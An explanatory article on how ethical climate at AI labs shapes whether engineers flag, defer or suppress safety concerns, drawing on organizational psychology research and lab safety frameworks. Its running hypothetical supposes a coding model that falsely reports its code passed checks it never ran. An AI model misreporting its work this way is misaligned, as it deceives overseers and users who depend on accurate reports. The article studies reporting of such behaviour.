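# How organizational ethical climate shapes safety decisions by engineers at AI labs

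## The decision to flag, defer or suppress a safety concern

Organizational ethical climate is the shared perception among an organization's members of what counts as right conduct there and how to handle ethical questions. Management researchers have studied it since the 1980s, mostly through staff surveys, to find out why similar people behave well in one workplace and badly in another. It matters at AI labs, the companies or company divisions that train frontier AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because these labs rely partly on their own staff to notice and report dangerous model behavior. A staff member has a safety concern when they believe that a model's behavior, or the way the lab tests or releases the model, could cause serious harm. Whether they flag, defer or suppress the concern depends partly on them and partly on the lab.

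Such concerns are not rare. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the most powerful internal models, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. An engineer with one odd test result faces a smaller and more awkward decision about whether to raise it.

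### A hypothetical case

Suppose an engineer is testing a coding model's speed three weeks before its release date. (The case and its numbers are invented.) Each test run gives the model a programming task and asks it to report what it did. In 6 of 400 runs, the model reports that its code passed its checks, but according to the logs it never ran them. Nobody told the model to lie, and the engineer found the false reports by accident.

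Six in 400 is 1.5%. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 15,000 false reports a day, some of them about code that runs in hospitals or banks. However, a fault in the logging software would produce the same observed rate.

The engineer has three choices:

- **Flag:** put the concern to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the lab. Sending the six logs to the safety team would do.
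- **Defer:** hold the concern back for now, or leave it to someone else's judgment, without dropping it. The engineer might wait until Thursday for a larger test.
- **Suppress:** withhold, soften or bury the concern, or stop someone else from raising it. The engineer might leave the six runs out of the write-up, or put them down to "logging noise" without looking. A manager who tells the engineer to forget about them is suppressing too.

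Organizational psychologists usually distinguish only voice and silence. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defined voice as informal, discretionary communication of ideas, concerns or problems to someone who could act on them, and silence as the withholding of such input. Someone with nothing to say is not silent, so an engineer who never noticed a problem has suppressed nothing. But silence covers both an engineer who is waiting to raise a safety concern and one who deleted the relevant logs, and the difference between deferring and suppressing a safety concern matters a good deal.

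### From the test log to the release decision

Labs have different procedures and publish only some of them. A concern typically goes from the first observation to a repeat test, then to the team lead, a safety review and the release decision.

At first, the engineer may be the only person who knows about a safety concern. Suppressing it is easiest at this stage, because the engineer can close a window on the screen without leaving a trace or needing anyone's help.

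The natural next step is to repeat the test, and the number of runs matters. If the true rate is 1.5% and the runs are independent, 50 new runs have a 47% chance of containing no false report. That chance falls to about 5% with 200 runs and about 1% with 300. An engineer who drops the concern after 50 clean runs has acted in good faith but could easily have missed a real problem. Someone who wanted to suppress the concern could also request a test of only 50 runs.

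The team lead, who has a release date and a list of other findings, then decides whether to pass on the six runs and how to describe them. It is easy to soften the finding at this point by changing "false reports in 1.5% of runs" to "occasional inaccuracies in task summaries". The safety reviewers, who never saw the logs, read only the second phrase. The lead might instead defer the decision by asking the people who trained the model whether they have seen this before.

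OpenAI has published its rules for the last two stages. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile test results and "any noteworthy observations" into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to go ahead, and can decide without the group. The board can reverse that decision. A concern that survives every earlier stage therefore reaches the decision-maker as advice. The company was reportedly revising the framework in August 2026, so these details may change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

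The engineer's finding also has no obvious place in such a review. The April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception is not a tracked category, but it appears in one of the claims that safeguards might support, that a model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer, with a scale for loss of control that covers deceptive behavior. Its lowest tier describes a model that deceives "in narrow, highly prompted scenarios", and the next tier a model that can reliably evade detection. The model in the hypothetical case fits neither description well, because it deceives without prompting, but rarely, and ordinary logs catch it. So the engineer has to argue that the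 finding belongs in the review at all, and a colleague who would rather wait has a respectable reason to do so.

Engineers at OpenAI can raise a safety concern without going through their team lead. The company lists "employee escalation" as one way it detects possible safety incidents, which staff then assess for severity and investigate. Under the April 2025 framework, any employee may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and may raise concerns about violations of the framework or its implementation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 25% for speak-up culture because the text guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. A more basic difficulty for the engineer is that a model that misreports its work in 1.5% of runs may not have violated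 anything. Since November 2026, outside assessors have also worked inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose assessors examine its models and monitoring under protocols that cover discussions with employees.

### When waiting is right, and when it becomes silence

Engineers sometimes have good reason to delay reporting a safety concern. An anomaly seen in only six runs is weak evidence, and the colleague who maintains the logging software might settle the question in ten minutes, so it is better to ask that colleague before alarming forty people. False alarms waste time, and safety reviewers who have chased five logging faults from the same engineer will probably be slower to read the sixth message, which may report a real problem.

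Some evidence suggests that employees benefit from waiting for the right time to speak up. In *How strategic silence enables employee voice to be valued and rewarded*, Parke, Tangirala and colleagues (2022) studied people who deliberately withhold untimely ideas or concerns. Across two field surveys and an online experiment, managers rated what these people did say as higher in quality, and gave them better evaluations and rewards. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Strategic Silence Helps Employees*, those who did this best considered how relevant the issue was, whether it was ready to be raised, and how responsive the listener was likely to be.

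It is doubtful how far this applies to safety concerns. The research measured managers' appreciation, and a manager can appreciate an employee whose silence let a serious fault through. Readiness is a sound test for the engineer because it amounts to asking for better evidence. Relevance is a worse test because it depends partly on whether speaking up fits the listener's goals, and three weeks before a release the listener's goal is to release. An engineer who followed that advice faithfully would hold back the concerns that managers least want to hear.

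Deferring a concern seems honest as long as the deferral has an end. "I will do 300 more runs by Thursday, and if one false report turns up I will write to the safety team" includes a date and a condition, which "Let's keep an eye on it" lacks. The date also has to be early enough for someone to use the result. If a retest finishes the day after release, the engineer has in effect suppressed the concern, even if unintentionally. Leaving the matter to a colleague works only if the colleague has agreed to take it on, because otherwise each may assume that the other is dealing with it.

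Deferring a concern can be risky even before release, because the lab may already be using the model for its own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

An engineer who delays raising a safety concern for a good reason may end up never raising it. *The Bridge*, a research digest from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, cites some evidence that apathy may be a more common cause of silence than fear, because people who doubt that speaking will change anything see no point in it. *Toward a culturally sensitive perspective on silence in organizations* lists four motives that researchers distinguish: fear (quiescent silence), resignation (acquiescent silence), protecting other people (prosocial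 silence) and self-interest (opportunistic silence). An engineer might dread the team lead's reaction, think the release date can't be moved, want to spare the friend who trained the model, or have a bonus that depends on the launch. To colleagues, all four look the same as waiting for another test result before speaking.

### Rest's four steps

In 1986 the psychologist James Rest divided moral behavior into four components, which *Putting the Pieces Back Together* lists as sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. These correspond to recognizing a moral issue, judging what ought to happen, deciding to do it, and doing it. The distinction is useful because working conditions can help or hinder a person at any step, and fixing a problem at one step does little for the others.

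In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones, building on Rest, argued that features of the issue itself, which he called its moral intensity, affect how people respond. In the hypothetical case, recognition fails if the engineer files the six runs as a quality bug. Judgment fails if the engineer sees the issue but concludes that 1.5% is acceptable, or that such calls belong to the safety team. Intention fails if the engineer thinks the lab should know but decides that a good relationship with the team lead matters more. Even an engineer who intends to report the problem may not act, because the message sits in a drafts folder or because nobody can say which of three reporting forms applies. Training in how to spot deceptive models would help with recognition, but it would not help an engineer who has already spotted the deception and is afraid of the team lead.

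Some evidence suggests that good collective reasoning is not enough for a team to act ethically. *The Ethical Climate and Context of Organizations* examined shared moral reasoning, shared moral emotion and members' shared confidence that they can act ethically in 117 work units. The three interacted in their effect on ethical behavior. A team could value honest reporting but still not report a safety concern because its members lack that confidence.

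### Climate, culture and two kinds of safety

Writers often confuse the several related terms for the setting in which people take these steps. Ethical climate is what people think is right in their organization. Surveys usually find five types, ranging from self-interest to respect for law and professional codes. *Ethical Culture in Organizations* (Roy, Newman and colleagues, 2023) defines ethical culture as the shared values, norms and beliefs about appropriate behavior that shape ethical decisions. In practice, this means whether employees believe the conditions for acting ethically are in place. An engineer's team has a shared climate if everyone agrees that an honest tester reports the six runs, while its culture includes whether the engineer can get time for a retest and whether people who delay a launch suffer for it.

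Ethical climate and ethical culture are hard to distinguish. Treviño, Butterfield and McCabe (1998), in *The Ethical Context in Organizations*, surveyed employees on both and found them somewhat different but strongly related. Roy and colleagues note an argument that the questionnaire from that study, which many researchers use to measure culture, is better suited to measuring climate. Findings reported under one label may well apply to the other.

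Safety climate is the shared meaning that staff attach to safety policies, practices and procedures, especially their sense of how high safety ranks when it competes with speed. Psychological safety is the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a problem without humiliation or punishment. According to *Employee Voice and Silence*, psychological safety is more closely tied to raising problems than to making suggestions, which makes it relevant to an engineer deciding whether to flag a concern. Other conditions also matter, because a team can feel entirely free to speak and still think six bad runs are not worth mentioning.

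*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, holds that culture affects which safety actions people find available, intelligible and legitimate. People still have to carry out those actions, such as sending logs.

### A literature about misconduct

Researchers have mainly studied ethical climate in occupations other than AI development, and in relation to misconduct such as theft and lying. Related research on culture also drew on misconduct. According to Roy and colleagues, one of its two main models came from 150 cases of unethical conduct by employees. In such cases, someone is at fault, a rule has usually been broken, and there is little doubt about what the person should have done.

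When a model behaves in a worrying way, often no person has committed misconduct. In the hypothetical case, the only false account came from the model. This might make flagging easier than the general research suggests, since the engineer need not accuse a colleague. It might also make flagging harder, because no rule has been broken and the engineer could be wrong about the logs. Both effects seem plausible, and studies of theft can't show which is right.

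The two kinds of concern overlap. If the team lead deletes the six runs from the report, a concern about a model becomes a concern about a person, and the older research applies much more directly. The employees who spoke to Mills doubted the models and also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise credits whistleblowers with exposing misconduct and identifying systemic risks.

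There is little direct evidence from AI workplaces to fill the gap. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 more, whom they reached through personal contacts and online forums. They found that ethical guidelines often don't make it into daily engineering work. This is plausible, but about half of the survey's respondents worked in general software development, and only three (5.9%) gave their job as AI software developer or engineer.

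## Types of ethical climate and how they are measured

There is little direct evidence from AI workplaces, so any prediction about the engineer has to start from the general theory of ethical climate. Most of that theory goes back to two works by the management scholars Bart Victor and John Cullen, *A Theory and Measure of Ethical Climate in Organizations* (1987) and *The Organizational Bases of Ethical Work Climates* (1988). They wanted to know how people in a workplace usually reason about right and wrong, not what they decide or whether the organization is ethical. Two AI labs could therefore have the same climate and still make opposite decisions about the six false reports.

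### Three criteria and three loci

Victor and Cullen sorted ethical climates by two features. The first, the ethical criterion, is the kind of standard people apply. The second, the locus of analysis, is whose interests or standards they refer to when they apply it.

The three criteria are egoism (maximizing self-interest), benevolence (serving the joint interests of everyone who counts) and principle (following duties, rules, laws or standards). They match broad families of moral philosophy and also the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In Kohlberg's theory, people start by avoiding punishment and seeking reward, move on to pleasing those around them and keeping order, and may finally reach principles they would hold even when local custom conflicts with them.

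The loci come from sociology. Robert Merton and Alvin Gouldner had distinguished "locals", who take their bearings from their own organization, from "cosmopolitans", who look to a profession or the wider society. Victor and Cullen added the individual, who refers to nobody else. Three criteria and three loci make nine possible climates:

| | Individual | Local | Cosmopolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Egoism** | Self-interest | Company interest | Efficiency |
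| **Benevolence** | Friendship | Team interest | Social responsibility |
| **Principle** | Personal morality | Company rules and procedures | Laws and professional codes |

The locus means something different in each row. Under egoism, it determines whether the gain that counts is the person's, the company's or the whole economy's, which is why "efficiency" is in the right-hand column. Under benevolence, it determines how far concern extends, from friends to colleagues to the public. Under principle, it determines where the standard comes from.

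Three engineers might all send the six logs to the safety team for different reasons. One does it because hospitals may use the model, one because the lab's testing manual requires it, and one because a fault discovered after release would lose customers. These reasons belong in the cells for social responsibility, company rules and company interest, respectively. Researchers ask employees about the climate because they can't infer it from a single decision.

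### From nine cells to five types

The 146 people in the 1987 survey were employed business students, university teachers, military personnel and managers at a trucking firm. For the 1988 study, Victor and Cullen surveyed people at a printing company, a savings and loan association, a manufacturing plant and a telephone company. About three-quarters of the people they approached replied, returning 872 questionnaires. Each respondent rated 26 statements about how people at work make decisions.

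Victor and Cullen then ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups together statements that the same people tend to rate alike. If employees saw their workplaces the way the grid does, nine groups should have appeared. There were five:

- **Instrumental:** self-interest and company interest, merged.
- **Caring:** friendship and team interest, together with statements about efficiency and social responsibility.
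- **Independence:** personal morality.
- **Rules:** company rules and procedures.
- **Law and code:** laws and professional codes.

Later researchers have mostly used these five types, but some of the cells behind them have weak support. Wnuk, Czerw and colleagues (2025), in *The Polish version of the Ethical Climate Questionnaire*, gave the same 26 statements to 434 employees in Poland and dropped six that fitted their types poorly. Three of the six came from the caring type and concerned working efficiently and doing right by customers and the public. The statement about customers and the public had a loading (the strength of its link to the type) of −0.004, where the minimum was 0.4. The other three came from the instrumental type and concerned the company's interests and controlling costs. The remaining 20 statements fitted the five types well, both in that sample and in a second one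 of 1,071 people.

Losing the statement about the public is a serious problem for an AI lab, because social responsibility is the cell closest to concern for people outside the lab. The remaining caring statements are about colleagues and "the other person", so a lab that used the shorter questionnaire would learn very little about whether its engineers think of the public. The cell may still describe a real climate, since social responsibility emerged as a separate type when Cullen, Victor and a colleague added ten statements and surveyed four accounting firms.

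Evidence for a separate rules type is also mixed. *Ethical climates and ethical behavior*, a 1991 dissertation on a sales organization, reproduced four of the five types but found a "service" climate instead of the rules type. In the Polish data, the rules type and the law and code type correlated at 0.72, so people who saw one in their company usually saw the other. A model that merged the two fitted the first Polish sample acceptably, but less well than one that kept them separate.

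### Several climates in one organization

Victor and Cullen also found in 1988 that climate differed within firms by position, tenure and workgroup. In 1995, James Weber reported that departments with different functions in a large American financial institution also had different climates. *Perceptions of Ethical Climate and Research Pressures in Different Faculties* covers three schools at the University of Split in Croatia. Laws and professional codes scored highest among engineers and in the humanities, and self-interest scored highest in the medical school.

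Such differences can be small. Across the three Croatian schools, laws and codes averaged 12.8 and company rules 12.6, and the intervals around them overlap almost completely, so there is little basis for calling either one the dominant climate. Departments do not always differ either. Wimbush, Shepard and Markham (1997) surveyed 639 employees of an American retail chain and found no significant difference in instrumental climate between the credit department, the central office and the shop floor.

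Still, an AI lab probably has more than one climate. Its product engineers, pretraining researchers and safety evaluators do different work, answer to different managers and often come from different professions. The engineer may work in one climate, and the people who decide what to do about the engineer's six runs may work in another.

### Scoring two invented teams

Respondents to the Ethical Climate Questionnaire rate each statement on a six-point scale from "completely false" to "completely true". The instructions tell them to describe their organization as it is, not as they would like it to be. Critics of early climate research had argued that measures of climate duplicated measures of job satisfaction, and this instruction keeps the two separate.

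Suppose a lab gives the 20-statement version, with four statements per type, to a product team and an evaluation team of four people each. (Both teams and all their scores are invented.) One product engineer rates the instrumental statements, with 1 for completely false and 6 for completely true:

- people protect their own interests above all else: 5
- people are mostly out for themselves: 4
- there is no room for personal morals: 3
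- people should do anything for the company's interests, whatever the consequences: 6

The engineer's instrumental score is (5 + 4 + 3 + 6) ÷ 4 = 4.5. The team's score is the average of its members' scores. Repeating this for every type gives each team a profile:

| Climate type | Product team | Evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Caring | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Independence | 2.4 | 3.2 |
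| Rules | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Law and code | 3.1 | 5.0 |

The product team scores highest on instrumental climate, and the evaluation team scores highest on law and code. But the product team also scores 4.0 on rules, so calling it "an instrumental team" would leave out useful information. Most researchers analyze the five scores separately.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different versions of the questionnaire. In *Relation between innovative work behavior and ethical climate perceptions among nursing personnel*, nurses rated 36 statements on a five-point scale. The study combined friendship and team interest into one eight-statement scale and scored two statements in reverse, so agreeing with them lowered the result.

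### Checking that the perception is shared

An ethical climate is by definition a shared perception, but an average rating can hide the fact that a team doesn't share one. Suppose the members of the two teams rate the statement that it is very important to follow the company's rules and procedures. The product team answers 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the evaluation team answers 2, 3, 5 and 6. Both teams average 4, but the evaluators disagree much more about how important the rules are at their company.

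Researchers measure agreement inside one team with an index called r<sub>wg</sub>. It compares the variance of the team's ratings (s²) with the variance that would result if members picked their answers at random:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − s² ÷ [(A² − 1) ÷ 12]

A is the number of answer options. With six options, the random variance is 35 ÷ 12, or about 2.92. The product team's ratings have a variance of 0.67, so its r<sub>wg</sub> is 1 − 0.67 ÷ 2.92 = 0.77. The evaluation team's variance is 3.33, which gives −0.14, and researchers usually treat negative values as zero. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.70 before a team's average counts as a shared view. On this evidence, the product team has a rules climate of middling strength, while the evaluation team's four members don't share a view of the rules.

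The index overstates how much a team shares an ethical climate when its members all lean towards the answers they think are expected, because their replies cluster near one end of the scale. In a pre-test for his 1995 study, Weber noticed that people rated statements very high or very low, so in the main survey he asked them to pick and rank the seven that best described their group.

A different statistic, the intraclass correlation or ICC(1), helps to establish whether teams differ from one another:

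ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ [MSB + (k − 1) × MSW]

MSB and MSW are the variance between teams and within teams, as calculated in an analysis of variance, and k is the number of people per team. If the product team rates "people are mostly out for themselves" at 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the evaluation team rates it at 2, 2, 3 and 3, MSB is 8 and MSW is 0.33, so ICC(1) is 7.67 ÷ 9 = 0.85. About 85% of the variation in ratings is therefore associated with team membership. Real surveys usually give far lower figures. For the statement about rules, the two team averages are equal, so MSB is 0 and ICC(1) is negative, even though the product team agrees internally. To claim that its teams have different climates, a lab would need evidence that members of each team agree and that the teams differ.

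Many studies cannot pass this test because of how they recruited people. Wnuk and colleagues' respondents worked for many different companies, so the study could show that the questionnaire is internally consistent but not that any workplace has a climate. Victor and Cullen's business students in 1987, who also had different employers, agreed with one another less than members of single organizations did, as the theory implies. *The Ethical Climate Questionnaire* (Cullen, Victor and Bronson, 1993) pooled three surveys of 1,167 people and found strong support for the questionnaire at the individual level, but it included too few organizations to support confident conclusions about groups.

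### Predictions for the engineer

The following predictions about the six false reports are based on the definitions of the five types and are not findings about AI labs.

In an **instrumental** climate, the engineer would first consider how the six runs affect their own interests and the team's. Reporting them three weeks before release could delay a launch that the team lead's standing, and perhaps the engineer's bonus, depends on. Leaving them out of the write-up would have no consequences that anyone is likely to trace. The engineer would probably suppress the concern or defer it without setting a date. But if the lab rewards people for finding faults, or if someone works out that false reports about hospital software would be more expensive than a late launch, the engineer would probably flag the runs as a commercial problem. A manager who later calculated that leaving the fault in place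 would cost the lab little would have no further reason to fix it.

A **caring** climate has the best reputation of the five, but its effect here depends on whom the engineer cares about. Good relations should make it easier to bring up an odd result that may turn out to be a logging fault, because colleagues will not mock a false alarm. Concern for customers also favors flagging the result. But an engineer who cares only about the team may think first of the friend who trained the model and has worked every weekend since August. The engineer might then suppress the problem out of kindness, by mentioning it only to the friend or by agreeing to call the false reports "occasional inaccuracies". The lab could not predict from a high caring score which of these to expect, since the statements that perform best in surveys are about people in the company.

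Under **independence**, the engineer follows their own conscience, so the decision depends on who ran the test. One engineer would write to the safety team the same evening, whatever the team lead thought, while another would decide that 1.5% is tolerable and tell nobody. Reporting should therefore vary more between engineers in this climate, but it won't necessarily be more common. The team lead has the same freedom, and may in good conscience leave the finding out of the summary.

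An engineer in a **rules** climate would look for the procedure. If the lab's testing manual requires staff to report any run in which a model misstates what it did, the engineer can send the six logs to the safety team quickly and without needing courage. Without such a rule, the engineer can follow every procedure and still leave the runs out. This is a risk with new kinds of model behavior, because people can only write rules about behavior they have imagined or seen. For example, deception was not a tracked category in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The engineer might put off raising the concern until someone decides which form applies, and colleagues would see this as diligence.

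In a **law and code** climate, the standard comes from outside the lab, and a team lead cannot waive it. The engineer will probably be more willing than in any other climate to go above the team lead or speak to a regulator. But if the engineer knows of no statute or professional code that limits false reports, they may conclude that false reports in 1.5% of runs are legal and need no further action. The prediction is much stronger for a clear violation, such as a false statement to a regulator about the test results.

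Under these predictions, the product engineer in the invented example is at risk of staying silent unless a rule specifically covers the problem, because the product team scores highest on instrumental and rules. An evaluator who found the same six runs would be more likely to report them. Letting the product engineer send the logs directly to the evaluation team would therefore help, because nobody on that team has a launch that depends on the result.

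Mixed climate profiles are normal, so the predictions are hard to test separately. In the first Polish sample, caring climate correlated at 0.53 with independence climate and at −0.48 with instrumental climate. A researcher who found more reporting in caring teams would have to show that it resulted from caring, rather than from the freedom to follow one's conscience or a lack of selfishness.

### The argument over principle

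None of the five types clearly describes an engineer who thinks people who rely on the model have a right to accurate reports, regardless of what the lab's manual or the law requires. In the "rules" and "law and code" climates, people comply with a standard that others wrote. In the "independence" climate, they follow their own beliefs, whatever those are.

In *Ethical Work Climate 2.0*, Weber and Opoku-Dakwa (2021) mainly objected that Victor and Cullen's framework has no room for organizations guided by arguably universal ethical principles, although Kohlberg's theory ranks such principles highest. They also objected that a purely descriptive scheme gives managers no guidance about which climate to prefer. *Ethical Behavior in Organizations* (2026), which adopts the revised questionnaire, explains that the revision keeps egoism but turns benevolence into a "conventional" climate, concerned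 with the well-being of one's own group. A principled climate now means one that appeals to rights, justice and the greater good. The revision also drops the individual locus and ranks the climates.

The revision handles the caring team better. A group that softens the six false reports to protect a friend has a conventional climate, which ranks below that of a team that asks what it owes users. The case for dropping the individual locus seems weaker, because independence is one of the types that surveys detect most reliably, and a lab would want to know whether its reporting depends on a few people's consciences. The ranking also rests on Kohlberg's order of development, and Weber and Opoku-Dakwa acknowledged that their examples of universal principles may reflect a Western bias. Almost all the evidence so far uses the older types, so anyone who draws on it has to keep them for now.

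### What the meta-analyses found

Martin and Cullen (2006) combined 42 studies in the first meta-analysis of ethical climate. Parboteeah and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Climates Across National Contexts*, updated it with research published up to November 2022. They screened 916 publications, kept those that reported usable statistics, and ended up with 293 independent samples from 46 countries. (Kish-Gephart and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis had set climate beside personal traits and features of the issue.) For each climate type they averaged the correlations with several outcomes, giving larger samples more weight and correcting for unreliable measurement:

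| Climate type | Commitment to the organization | Dysfunctional behavior (95% interval) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | −0.30 | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35) | 0.04 |
| Caring | 0.53 | −0.28 (−0.36 to −0.20) | 0.21 |
| Independence | 0.24 | −0.20 (−0.30 to −0.10) | 0.17 |
| Rules | 0.34 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.20) | 0.13 |
| Law and code | 0.39 | −0.27 (−0.41 to −0.13) | 0.16 |

The associations run in the same directions as in the 2006 analysis. People who see their workplace as instrumental report less commitment and more dysfunctional behavior, while the other four types are associated with more commitment and less dysfunctional behavior. This analysis also covers performance, which the 2006 one did not. Only the caring type is clearly linked to performance, because the intervals for the other four types all include zero. A check for unpublished null results did not change the direction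 or significance of the findings.

Dysfunctional behavior is the outcome closest to suppressing a safety concern, and its correlations with climate are modest. Squared, they show that climate is associated with between 4% and 8% of the variation. The four favorable types overlap too much to tell from these figures which best prevents misconduct. Caring stands out for its correlation with how people feel about their employer and, less strongly, with performance, but devoted, productive staff at a lab could still keep quiet about a faulty model. Results also varied widely between studies. For instrumental climate and dysfunctional behavior, the standard deviation of the observed correlations was 0.28, larger than the average correlation.

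Most frontier labs are in the United States or China, which supplied 108 and 29 of the samples. Parboteeah and colleagues combined all the desirable outcomes and compared regions. The instrumental type's average correlation with these outcomes was −0.20 in English-speaking countries and −0.27 in the East Asian group that includes China. They found no significant relationship in Southern Asia, Latin Europe or sub-Saharan Africa. The general pattern therefore probably holds where the labs are, at least for the outcomes in the analysis. The five main outcome categories did not include whether people raised a concern.

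Much of this evidence comes from single surveys in which the same person rates the climate and reports on behavior. Respondents who are fed up with their employer are likely to rate both badly, which inflates the correlation. A single survey also cannot show whether an instrumental climate leads people to misbehave or whether people who misbehave describe everyone else as selfish. Newman, Round and colleagues (2017) reviewed a decade of this research in *Ethical Climates in Organizations* and called for studies of how climates change and more work at different levels of an organization.

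*Ethical climates and ethical behavior*, the 1991 dissertation on a sales organization, tested 20 links between five climates and four behaviors: lying, stealing, disobeying orders and being an accomplice to a crime. Among individuals, 12 of the 20 were significant and in the expected direction. The dissertation also tested outcomes that a company can measure without asking its staff for their opinions. Those results are a reason for caution, because it found none of the links it had predicted between climate and profitability, or between climate and shrinkage, the stock that shops lose to theft and error.

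## How personal traits and the work situation combine

In Parboteeah and colleagues' meta-analysis, climate statistically explained only 4% to 8% of the variation in dysfunctional behavior, so differences between people could explain much of the rest. In *Ethical Decision Making in Organizations* (1986), the management scholar Linda Treviño had proposed a person-situation interactionist model to account for both. She argued that how someone reasons about right and wrong affects what they do, but their other traits and their workplace determine how closely their actions follow that reasoning.

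### Stages of moral reasoning

Treviño's model begins with an ethical dilemma and with the person's stage of moral reasoning, an idea she took from Kohlberg. He described six stages in three levels: preconventional (stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and principled (5 and 6). The stages concern the reasons that people find convincing, not the choices they make. An engineer at any stage could find a reason to flag the six false reports or to keep quiet about them, as these invented examples show:

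| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason to flag | A reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | "They'll blame me if this comes out later." | "The team lead will be furious." |
| 2 | Getting something in return | "The safety team will owe me a favor." | "I'd lose the launch bonus." |
| 3 | Meeting the expectations of people close by | "My colleagues count on honest tests." | "My friend trained this model." |
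| 4 | Keeping to rules, laws and duties | "The manual says to report it." | "No rule covers this." |
| 5 and 6 | Following principles that apply to everyone | "Users have a right to accurate reports." | "A false alarm could delay a tool that patients need." |

Many researchers measure moral reasoning with Rest's Defining Issues Test. It presents dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife, and asks people to rank the considerations that matter most. Their score rises with the weight they give to considerations from Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6.

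Kohlberg's research placed most American adults at stages 3 and 4, which is why the workplace matters so much in Treviño's model. People at stage 3 consider what those around them expect, and people at stage 4 consider what the rules and the proper authorities require, so at work both groups look to colleagues, manuals and managers. Preconventional engineers also respond to their surroundings, but mainly to rewards and punishments. Only principled engineers have a standard that doesn't depend on the people they work with. Treviño also expected managers to reason at a lower stage about real problems at work than about hypothetical ones, so a good score on Rest's test may overstate how well they reason on the job.

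Rules are little help with the six false reports, so an engineer who would gladly obey a rule has to look at what the team lead and the other engineers do.

### From judgment to action

An engineer may conclude that the lab ought to know about the false reports and still not send the logs. Treviño named three traits that affect whether people act on their judgment:

- **Ego strength:** how firmly a person holds to their convictions and resists impulses.
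- **Field dependence:** how much a person relies on others to interpret an ambiguous situation.
- **Locus of control:** how far a person believes that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) or on outside forces (external).

She expected judgment and action to match most closely in people with high ego strength, low field dependence and an internal locus of control. This consistency is not always an advantage, because an engineer with strong convictions who has decided that 1.5% is an acceptable error rate will be harder to talk out of it.

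The situational part of the model also has three elements. The immediate job context includes rewards, punishments, time pressure and scarce resources. Organizational culture includes shared norms, the conduct of colleagues, the demand for obedience, and whether people feel responsible for the consequences of their actions. The character of the work matters over a longer period, because some jobs give people practice in seeing a problem from someone else's side and settling moral conflicts, which Treviño thought could raise their stage of reasoning. A safety evaluator who spends years asking how a model could hurt its users probably gets more of this practice than an engineer who measures the model's speed.

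Suppose two engineers on the same team, Priya and Daniel, each find the six false reports. They are at the same stage of moral reasoning and agree that the lab should know. They have the same team lead, release date and bonus. Priya has an internal locus of control and trusts her own reading of the logs, so she writes to the safety team that afternoon. Daniel thinks the launch will go ahead whatever he writes. He is also unsure what the logs mean and notices that nobody else has complained about the model, so he waits.

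If a colleague had reported a similar fault last month and received a prompt answer, Daniel would be much more likely to write, while Priya would do the same thing either way. The same workplace change would therefore affect two teammates differently.

A clear procedure should narrow the gap between Priya and Daniel. *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited* (Judge and Zapata, 2015) found that personality predicts job performance better where work is unstructured and people have discretion. Reporting a concern is not the same as job performance, but the principle seems likely to apply. If the lab had a rule that any false report goes to the safety team within a day, Priya and Daniel would probably both send the logs. Without that rule, whether the logs are sent depends much more on which of them ran the test.

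### People, issues and organizations compared

In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño drew on more than 30 years of research to compare how the person, the issue and the organization influence unethical choice, which included both what people intended to do and what they did. They combined 136 samples with 43,914 people, including employees and university students. After averaging the correlations for each factor, they used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships at once, to see which factors still mattered when considered together.

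Barends, Capezio and colleagues (2019), in *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations*, a review for the British professional body for human resources, give the main results. Positive figures mean more unethical choice:

| Factor | Kind of influence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced moral reasoning | Person | −0.16 |
| External locus of control | Person | 0.13 |
| Machiavellianism (cynicism and a readiness to manipulate people) | Person | 0.27 |
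| Agreement among others that the act is wrong | Issue | −0.34 |
| Egoistic climate | Organization | 0.14 |
| Benevolent climate | Organization | −0.29 |
| Principled climate | Organization | −0.31 |

The three climates correspond to Victor and Cullen's three criteria, so "egoistic" covers the instrumental type. Having a code of conduct made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.07), but employees whose organizations enforced one made fewer unethical choices (a correlation of about 0.41 in size). Age and gender had little effect once the researchers controlled for other factors. Ethical culture did not improve the prediction beyond climate and code enforcement, which fits the difficulty of telling culture and climate apart.

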